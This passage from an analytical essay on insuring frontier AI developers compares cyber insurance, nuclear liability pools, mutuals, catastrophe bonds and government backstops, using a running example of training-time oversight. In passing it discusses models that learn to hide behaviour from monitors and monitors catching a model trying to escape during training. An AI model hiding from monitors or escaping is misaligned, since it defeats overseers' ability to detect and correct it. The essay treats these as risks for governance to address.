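The top result depends on a very small group of companies, those without the software. Overall, 9.6% of companies had an incident, and the ratio implies a rate of about 8% for those with the software and 45% for those without it. But 96% of companies already had it, so a sample of 1,000 would include only 40 without it. Marsh McLennan does not give the sample size.

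The analysts looked at each precaution separately, without adjusting for the others. A company that doesn't enforce secure settings probably neglects other precautions too, so the ratio for secure settings probably reflects their effects as well. The figures for fixing flaws suggest the same problem. Fixing critical flaws quickly should matter more than fixing high-severity ones, which are less dangerous, yet it has a lower ratio. Perhaps only very well-run companies fix the less urgent flaws within a week.

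The MFA results show even more clearly why the ratios shouldn't be read as effects. If they were effects, requiring MFA for administrator accounts would make an incident about 18% more likely. It seems more plausible that companies attackers often target are also more likely to require it. Marsh McLennan concludes that MFA helps mainly when a company uses it everywhere. That makes sense, but companies that use it everywhere could also differ from others in ways that explain the gap between 0.85 and 1.44.

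Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) repeated the exercise and found more modest differences. Companies with phishing-resistant MFA were 9% less likely to be breached than those with ordinary MFA. Each additional 25% of computers with software to detect attacks was associated with a 10% lower chance of a breach, or about a third lower if all computers had it rather than none. Companies that rehearsed their response to an attack were 13% less likely to suffer a serious incident. Rehearsals mostly help after an attacker has got in, so holding them is probably another sign of a well-run company, though Marsh thinks they also lead companies to improve their other precautions.

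All these figures come from a broker that sells insurance and security advice, and outsiders cannot check its data. An insurer can set accurate prices using only a correlation, but a discount meant to reduce harm needs evidence that the precaution itself reduces losses, because careless companies might buy the precaution to earn the discount and change nothing else. An insurer could test whether a security tool reduces claims by giving it to a random half of its customers and comparing their later claims with those of the other half.

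### Why insurers learned so little

Schwarcz and Wolff think cyber insurance mostly failed to make companies more secure, and they expect AI insurance to fail for similar reasons. Insurers started with very little data. Companies had to report breaches of personal data, but they could usually keep other attacks secret and had good reason to do so. The data also went out of date quickly, because attackers changed their methods when companies improved their defences.

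An insurer could have learned more by inspecting its customers' systems. But a customer that dislikes inspections can go to a rival that requires only a questionnaire, and brokers, who want an easy sale, press insurers to check less. This competition would affect even an insurer that knew what to look for.

Cyber insurers have learned less than they should have from their own claims about which precautions work. After an attack, the insurer often provides a lawyer to manage the investigation, and the lawyer may not want anyone to record which safeguards were missing, because people suing the company could use that record. The insurer then pays the claim without finding out what would have prevented the attack. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) agrees that this happens and adds that lawyers sometimes even stop outside investigators from sharing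 their findings with the company that was attacked.

This is Ramakrishnan's worry about liability in another form, and the problem would probably be worse after an AI accident, when damages could be in the billions.

The evidence for Schwarcz and Wolff's claim about pricing is strong, at least for the period before the ransomware surge. Their broader claim, that insurance did little to improve security, is harder to establish because nobody knows how secure the same companies would have been without it.

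### Did insurers improve after 2021?

Trout thinks insurers have started to overcome these problems. Many now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of relying on an annual questionnaire, and get further information from the large cloud companies that host those systems. They have also agreed on some minimum requirements, including multi-factor authentication and software that detects attacks on individual computers.

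MFA did spread, and Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that by 2025 it was so common that it no longer distinguished companies well. Insurers probably deserve some credit, but regulators and software companies were also promoting it, and some customers would have adopted it anyway.

There is less evidence that the new requirements reduced losses. In 2024, US insurers paid out 48.7% of an average premium of $1,621, or about $790 per policy. The average premium in 2020 was $685, so insurers would have paid less per policy that year even if they had paid out all of it in claims. The loss ratio therefore recovered because premiums rose, not because claims became cheaper.

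The precautions may still have worked. The average policy may cover more than it used to, and there were more attacks, with the number of claims rising by nearly 40% in 2024 alone. According to Reinsurance News, AM Best believes that better security among customers is helping to contain losses, though the market's totals cannot show by how much.

Trout also argues that the losses of 2020 and 2021 are weak evidence of how well insurers judge cyber risk. He blames the pandemic, which forced companies to move staff to remote work before they had made it secure. But ransomware was already getting worse in 2019, so the pandemic is at most part of the explanation. Trout and colleagues have since offered a different explanation, suggesting that earlier minimum requirements might have spread MFA in time to limit the surge, but that competition between insurers hindered such requirements.

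Trout's best example of accurate pricing is also not very convincing. In 2017, the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $3bn of insured losses, yet the cyber loss ratio was only 32.4%. According to slides by Romanosky and colleagues, the whole US cyber market collected roughly $2bn a year in premiums around that time, so most of the $3bn must have fallen on other kinds of insurance or on insurers in other countries.

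#### Sharing data

Trout and colleagues blame much of the trouble on insurers keeping their data to themselves. Each hoped to gain an advantage by knowing more than its rivals, but none had enough data to learn quickly. Large insurers did not set up CyberAcuView, a company to combine their data, until 2021.

Insurers for American anaesthetists did much better. In response to rising premiums in the 1970s, they worked with the doctors' professional society to collect confidential claims and study what had gone wrong. Doctors who adopted the resulting safety practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better equipment and training must have contributed, but many specialists regard the claims project as one of the main causes.

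The anaesthetists' insurers had thousands of similar operations to compare and could find out what the anaesthetist had done in each. Cyber insurers had many claims but poor records of their customers' precautions. An insurer of frontier developers would have hardly any claims.

### Applying the lesson to training runs

The lack of claims is a major obstacle. Suppose ten frontier developers each carry out one large training run a year, and an insurer wants to confirm from accident records that the oversight in the running example cuts the risk from 1% to 0.6%. The insurer would need records of about 7,800 runs with the oversight and 7,800 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Collecting them would take more than 1,500 years. US cyber insurers have 4.37 million policies, so they can observe 15,600 customers in a single year.

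Counting smaller incidents would give the insurer more data, but still too little. If 10% of runs had such an incident without the oversight and 6% had one with it, the insurer would need about 1,400 runs to detect the difference, which would take 140 years at ten runs a year. The insurer therefore cannot do what cyber insurers did and wait for claims to show which precautions work.

Planted faults could provide evidence much faster, since a tester can put many of them into one run. About 80 faults in each of two runs would be enough to distinguish an overseer who catches 80% from one who catches 60%. The insurer would still have to judge how much a higher catch rate lowers the chance of a real accident, with no claims to check that judgement against.

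Having a few large customers would also make it affordable to inspect each one. An insurer that earns $1,621 from the average cyber policy cannot afford to send an expert to every customer, but a $0.5m inspection of an AI developer would cost only 2.5% of a $20m premium. The inspection could be far more thorough than a questionnaire, as long as the developer could not switch to an insurer that did not require an inspection.

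#### Is oversight like multi-factor authentication?

Some oversight is fairly easy to check. An insurer could use training logs to confirm that the developer's monitors covered 95% of training episodes, much as it can confirm that a customer has turned on multi-factor authentication for every account.

It is harder to tell whether the monitoring works. A better comparison is a security operations centre, the team that watches a company's network for attacks. Help Net Security reports that Marsh's 2025 study found a team's capabilities mattered more than whether a company had one. A questionnaire may not capture those capabilities. In the 2023 data, a basic monitoring team had a signal strength of 2.19, compared with 1.56 for a team that also claimed a longer list of capabilities, such as round-the-clock staffing.

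External scanning would not help much either, because it can detect an insecure computer connected to the internet but not whether anyone responds to alarms during a private training run. To learn that, an insurer would need the developer to grant it access like METR's at Anthropic.

*Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* analyses an alternative, in which the insurer investigates only after an accident and refuses to pay if the developer lied. In the running example, a developer with $5bn of risk-rated cover would pay a $50m premium without the oversight. It could spend $2m to fake the oversight and lower its premium to $30m, saving $18m overall. But without real oversight, it would have a 1% chance of an accident, and it could then lose the $5bn of cover. Lying would stop being profitable if the insurer had at least a 36% chance of uncovering the lie after an accident.

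This method is cheap because the insurer investigates only when it faces a claim. But it works only if the developer keeps logs honestly and the insurer can see them while lawyers are preparing for a very large lawsuit.

#### Changing threats and shared failures

Attackers made cyber risk hard to predict by adapting to each new defence. Trout expects less of this adaptation with AI, except where systems scheme against their developers. The exception matters for training-time oversight, because a model that learns to hide its behaviour from a monitor is adapting much as an attacker would. A monitor's catch rate on one model might therefore be a poor predictor of its catch rate on the next.

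Trout and colleagues note that AI data becomes outdated within months, so insurers have less to gain by hoarding it than they did with cyber data. They also think much of it is less sensitive than cyber data. That is probably true of data on how often a chatbot makes false statements, but developers guard information about training closely, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's report showed.

Cyber insurers worry that a fault in a widely used operating system or cloud service could hit many customers at once. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused between $400m and $1.5bn of insured losses, but did not lead to large premium increases. An insurer of frontier developers would find it harder to absorb losses, even if accidents were independent. If it sold each of ten developers $1bn of cover for $20m a year, a single $1bn claim would equal five years of premiums.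 Accidents might also be linked, because several developers could use the same flawed monitoring method.

#### Customers that can leave

MFA also spread because it is cheap compared with losing insurance. An insurer would find it much harder to make a company spend $50m on oversight by threatening to refuse cover, because a company that can pay for its own losses can ignore the threat.

Many large companies have already left the cyber insurance market, at least in part. Fred Eslami of AM Best told Mixides that, for several years, big companies with good security have been moving their cyber risk into captives, which are insurers they own. Their claims do not appear in the regulators' figures, so other insurers cannot learn from them. Frontier AI developers are rich enough to insure themselves this way too.

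## Covering catastrophic losses

A developer that insures itself through a captive insurer loses very little coverage, because ordinary insurers would not cover the accidents that most justify oversight. Several proposals would have rival developers, investors or taxpayers cover those accidents instead. Most borrow ideas from nuclear power, where a single accident could also cost more than any company could pay.

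### Why ordinary insurance stops short

Insurers often judge new risks against a checklist that Baruch Berliner published in 1982. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an industry assessment in which generative AI failed three of the checklist's tests outright. Insurers cannot tell how often losses will occur or how large the worst one could be, and they know far less about the risk than their customers do.

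One faulty model could also cause losses for many policyholders at once, since three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues.

The size of the potential losses is another obstacle. Trout expects insurers to stop at about $500m, which is 2.5% of the $20bn accident in the running example. Sellers reports that Anthropic's share prospectus disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses with no upper limit.

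Insurers can handle rare disasters they have thought about in advance. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and coped fairly well with Covid-19, while insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Trout concludes that identifying a danger is much of the work of preparing for it, even when the estimates are poor. Any scheme for AI catastrophes therefore needs somebody with money at stake to study them before they happen.

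### How nuclear power covers its accidents

In the 1950s, American utilities would not build nuclear reactors without insurance, and nobody would sell it to them. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the industry's liability and arranged the payments in layers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current amounts.

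| Order of payment | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Private insurers, in return for an annual premium | $500m per site |
| 2 | Every reactor operator, after the accident | Up to about $158m per reactor, or $15bn from 95 reactors |
| 3 | The same operators, if a court expects claims to exceed the first two amounts | About $7.9m more per reactor, or $750m in all |
| 4 | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount |

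The worst American nuclear power accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost private insurers about $71m in claims and legal fees. The insurers had $140m available, so other reactor operators paid nothing.

The private insurance gives nuclear operators only a small incentive to take care. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells it, adds a surcharge to the premium when its inspectors find problems. But the average premium for a site with one reactor is only $1.1m a year, so avoiding even a surcharge that doubled it would not save enough to pay for much safety work.

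The operators' pool gives each company a reason to watch the others, because an operator with one reactor owes up to $158m for an accident at another company's plant, the same as for one at its own.

The government's own guarantee did little to encourage care. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, explains that the government set its fees by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate. An operator could lower the fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more safely.

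#### Inspections and peer review

After Three Mile Island, the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants and share good practice. Membership is effectively compulsory, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that insures the plants themselves, requires it. (A mutual is an insurer owned by its customers.)

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) normally keeps its findings private. But when one utility ignored repeated warnings, INPO sent its findings to the company's board and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) takes this episode from a 1996 book on INPO by Joseph Rees, who judged the institute very effective.

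There is good evidence that the insurers understood the risk. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious reactor damage about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. Trout also reports that the insurers' ratings of individual plants agree with those of INPO and the NRC.

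It is much harder to show that insurers or INPO made the plants safer. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and every operator joined INPO, so there is no comparison group of plants that had the regulator but not the peer reviews. The case of the dismissed executives suggests that INPO and the NRC needed each other, since INPO's warning carried more weight once it reached an agency that could shut the plant.

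AI developers may also find peer review harder to accept than nuclear operators did. Most nuclear operators at the time were local monopolies that lost nothing by helping one another, while frontier developers compete for the same customers and guard their training methods.

### Four designs in the running example

Suppose five frontier developers are each in the same position as the developer in the running example. The oversight costs each of them $50m, so a developer would adopt it for the money alone only under a design where the last column shows at least $50m.

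| Design | Who pays for a $20bn accident, in order | What the oversight saves the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory mutual, $2bn of cover | Mutual $2bn, developer $5bn, victims $13bn | $28m |
| Shared residual liability | Developer $5bn, its four rivals $15bn | $20m |
| Catastrophe bond, $1.5bn | Investors $1.5bn, developer $3.5bn, victims $15bn | $50m |
| Government backstop, free | Developer $5bn, taxpayers $15bn | $20m |
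| Government backstop, risk-based fee | Developer $5bn, taxpayers $15bn | $80m |

### A mutual owned by the developers

Trout would require the few leading developers to carry at least $2bn of cover each for a list of named catastrophes. They could not buy it from insurers they own, and the insurer would need a high financial rating. Since nobody sells such cover, he would encourage the developers to form a mutual. If they refused, the government could force ordinary insurers to form a pool, much as it did for nuclear power. The pool would charge more than a mutual, which would give the developers a reason to form one.

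The mutual's members pay in advance through their premiums. In the example, the expected payout is $20m a year for each developer, or $100m for all five, so a single $2bn claim would equal 20 years of expected payouts. The mutual would need a lot of capital from the start, or the right to bill its members after an accident, as the nuclear pool does.

With risk-rated insurance, the oversight saves a developer $8m in premiums and $20m in damages. Closing the gap through price alone would take $7.5bn of mandatory insurance, on top of the $5bn the developer can pay itself.

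A mutual could instead make the oversight a condition of membership, and no member could leave for a more lenient insurer. But the members own the mutual, and on these figures they would vote against the condition, because it would cost each of them $50m and save each $28m. They would vote for it if they expected one company's accident to hurt the others enough. The condition would pay for itself if an accident cost each of the other four developers $1.4bn in lost profits, perhaps because the public turned against AI. That is a small sum for companies of this size, and Trout and colleagues expect an "AI Three Mile Island" to damage the whole industry.

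*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, 2026) adds that a mutual would review its members' incidents and pool their safety research. Pooling would ease the copying problem because members would share the cost of each discovery.

Shipowners have insured one another against large liabilities through mutual clubs for about 170 years, and the clubs cover over 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. An AI mutual would have five members, so it would have far less experience to learn from than the clubs, which cover thousands of ships.

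#### Could the mutual become a cartel?

Five dominant companies that together set a mutual insurer's safety standards could make membership too expensive for a newcomer, or agree on a standard that costs them nothing. A mutual with no competitors also has a reason to keep standards low if liability is based on negligence. Courts tend to judge a company against normal practice in its industry, so a higher standard would make every member easier to sue.

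Trout would remove that reason by making developers strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a cap set well above what they could pay. Regulators could also control premiums, and the law could open membership to any developer that met the standard and give outsiders a vote on what the standard should be.

Antitrust law may be less of an obstacle than it looks. Friedman thinks courts would probably accept genuine cooperation on safety, but he would write an exemption into the statute to be sure. Nylen (2026), in *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says*, reports that the Trump administration is considering updating its antitrust guidance on cybersecurity to address threats from AI. The hard cases would be agreements to delay a model until its monitors pass a test, because they would both improve safety and restrict competition.

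### Making rivals pay the shortfall

Friedman proposes shared residual liability, which resembles the nuclear operators' pool but takes effect only after the developer that caused the catastrophe has paid everything it can. The other frontier developers then pay the rest, in proportion to the risk each one poses. He takes the idea from the state associations through which American insurers cover the customers of an insurer that fails.

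In the example, the four rivals would owe $3.75bn each. The developer would still lose its $5bn, so the amount it saves through its own oversight would not change. But that oversight would also save each rival $15m in expected payments, or $60m in total, twice the $30m gap.

The rivals therefore have a strong reason to make a deal. If all five developers bought the oversight, each would spend $50m and save $80m, $60m of it because the others were safer. But each would gain $30m by cheating while the others kept their word, so the deal needs inspections. Developers are unlikely to let competitors read their training logs, so they would probably have to hire an outside evaluator.

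The formula for dividing the bill could also reward oversight directly. Friedman suggests measuring riskiness by such things as computing power, model size and AI revenue, none of which would fall if a developer supervised training more closely. But the formula could also cut a developer's share by a fifth for verified oversight. Since the expected cost of covering the other four developers is $150m, this would save the developer $30m and close the gap. The saving would fall to $18m if the other four already had the oversight, because they would have fewer accidents.

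A developer may take less care if its rivals pay for its mistakes. Friedman answers that it must exhaust its own money first, so it has as much to lose as before. But he is reluctant to apply this rule rigidly, because bankruptcy might send the developer's staff and technology to a less careful rival. He considers having the rivals start paying earlier, and perhaps treating their payments as a loan. Without repayment, this would considerably weaken the developer's motive to take care. If its rivals took over after the first $2bn, the oversight would save it only $8m in damages.

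Shared liability also cannot cover losses larger than the developers' combined ability to pay. The five developers in the example could pay $25bn between them, so a disaster that did $125bn of damage, like Hurricane Katrina, would bankrupt all five and leave victims $100bn short.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors as a group have far more money than insurers, and catastrophe bonds already let them take on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests similar bonds for AI. A separate company would hold the investors' money in safe assets while the developer paid them interest. If a defined disaster occurred, some or all of the money would pay for the damage. Otherwise the investors would get their money back when the bond ended.

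The interest rate would be high because investors would want the expected loss plus four to six times that amount for taking a poorly understood risk. AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2% a year, which gives a rate of 10% to 14%. Five developers paying $10m a year each could support $350m to $500m of cover.

A high multiple makes safety more valuable. In the running example, suppose investors want to be paid the expected loss plus five times that amount. They would charge 6% a year without the oversight and 3.6% with it. On a $1.5bn bond, the lower rate saves the developer $36m. The oversight also cuts the expected cost of the $3.5bn of damages the developer would have to pay itself by $14m. The total saving is $50m, just enough to pay for the oversight.

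This requires investors to believe that the oversight works. The AI Frontiers proposal would give investors an independent index of each developer's safety practices and tie the interest rate to it, but someone would have to do the inspections behind the index. Trout and colleagues raise the same objection to the idea that a bond market could reveal the risk by itself.

A developer would not buy the bond voluntarily either, because without the oversight it would pay $90m a year for cover with an expected value of $15m. AI Frontiers notes that regulators could make the bonds compulsory. In cyber insurance, where bonds are voluntary, they provide only about 0.5% of the cover.

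Investors have reason to hesitate before buying catastrophe bonds that cover AI. An AI disaster would probably bring down the stock market, which a Florida hurricane usually does not, so they would lose money on the bonds just as their technology shares fell. They could hedge by betting against those shares, but that also costs money.

#### What should trigger the payment?

A bond needs a precise definition of disaster, and each kind has a weakness:

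- A court award is accurate, but victims and investors could wait years for it.
- A measurable event, such as a model taking control of more than a set amount of computing power, is quick to establish but may be a poor guide to harm.
- Total AI losses across the industry avoid arguments about who was at fault, but a careful developer's bond could then pay out because of a careless rival.

A measurable event could be a poor guide to whether a catastrophe has happened. If the trigger had been models breaking into other companies' computers, the Hugging Face attack would have released the money, although the damage was small compared with a catastrophe. The same trigger would not release the money if a model helped someone make a biological weapon without leaving its own servers.

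AI Frontiers suggests a compromise in which a measurable event moves the money into a holding account and a court later decides whether to release it. This would protect the money from withdrawal but would not get it to victims any faster. It also would not help with a disaster that the definition of the event left out.

### A government backstop

A backstop is a promise to pay the losses that remain after private money runs out. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes putting federal reinsurance behind two private layers: compulsory liability insurance for each developer, and an industry pool for smaller, recurring losses. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act but introduce it in stages.

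The United States created a different kind of backstop after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Insurers had covered terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5bn. They then excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply. Chicago's O'Hare airport had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Major construction projects stopped because banks required insurance that builders could no longer buy.

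The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer terrorism cover again. After a large attack, an insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the kinds of insurance the Act covers. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses, and can recover some of the money later through a charge on policyholders. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection.

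The programme restored the market, but Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. The same policy would probably do more harm in AI, because a developer can do a great deal to prevent its own accidents, unlike the owner of an office block, who can do little to stop terrorists.

According to AI Frontiers, the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack in detail each year and asks insurers to estimate what it would cost them. It would be worth copying this exercise for AI by asking insurers what would happen if a model escaped during training, which would make them study such an accident before they had to pay for one.

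#### Is a free backstop a subsidy to risk?

A government backstop's effect on the developer's incentive depends on where it starts. In the running example, a backstop above $5bn leaves the incentive unchanged, because the developer could never have paid for that part of the harm. Taxpayers pay victims the $15bn they would otherwise have lost. If the backstop started at $2bn, oversight would save the developer only $8m, and the gap between its cost and that saving would grow from $30m to $42m.

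Supporters of a backstop also argue that the government is already the insurer of last resort, regardless of the law, because after a disaster it would be very hard for it to refuse relief to victims or let an essential industry collapse. Trout concludes that the government should charge for this protection in advance, at a price that reflects the risk.

In his plan, developers would pay a fee for each training run above a certain size. The fee would work like the tax on risk, except that victims could claim compensation from the government if an accident happened.

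Trout would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers. Each expert would give an estimate and also predict what the others would say. The survey would pay most for answers that prove more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of experts put the chance of a disaster above 1%, but the group had predicted that only 10% would, those who gave that answer would earn a bonus. In theory, experts do best by answering honestly as long as they expect most of the others to do so.

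Developers would also want to keep their fees down, so Trout suggests leaving each developer's estimates out of the calculation of its own fee. Developers could still agree to give low estimates for one another, which he would punish with heavy fines.

His sample survey question is how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. A fee based only on the answer would discourage large training runs but, like the nuclear fees, would not reward careful supervision. For the fee to do that, survey respondents would have to estimate the risk of the same run with and without the oversight.

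Trout would spend the fees on safety research, using a matching formula that favours projects several developers want. A project's total funding would be the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers gave $1m each, the project would receive $16m, $12m of it from the government. If one developer gave $4m, the government would add nothing.

The government could attach other conditions to a backstop, such as better security or access for inspectors. It would also need to define what the backstop covers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". When writing the definition, the government could easily overlook accidents inside a developer's own training system.

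### Losses that nobody could pay

All these funds are small compared with the worst possible losses. Trout and colleagues estimate the direct health losses from Covid-19 in the United States alone at more than $10tn, several hundred times what the nuclear layers could raise. If society collapsed or humanity went extinct, no courts could award damages and there might be nobody to receive them.

The threat of having to pay damages afterwards cannot make a developer more careful about extinction. Trout accepts that even governments are judgment-proof against a risk of this kind. Bond prices would not reflect this risk, because investors would lose everything in such a disaster whether or not they had bought the bond.

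A fee paid before training does not have this problem, but like a tax on extinction risk, it would amount to a ban.

Defenders of these schemes can reply that cover for a $20bn accident may also make a much larger one less likely. This effect is plausible for training-time oversight, because a monitor that catches a model trying to escape is useful however much damage the escape would do. It is much less plausible for a filter that blocks only the event named in a bond. Weil's plan for punitive damages also depends on precautions against smaller accidents reducing the risk of larger ones.

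An insurer has no financial reason to look for dangers that its policy does not cover. A government that wanted inspections for signs of an extinction risk would have to order the insurer to do them or send its own inspectors.
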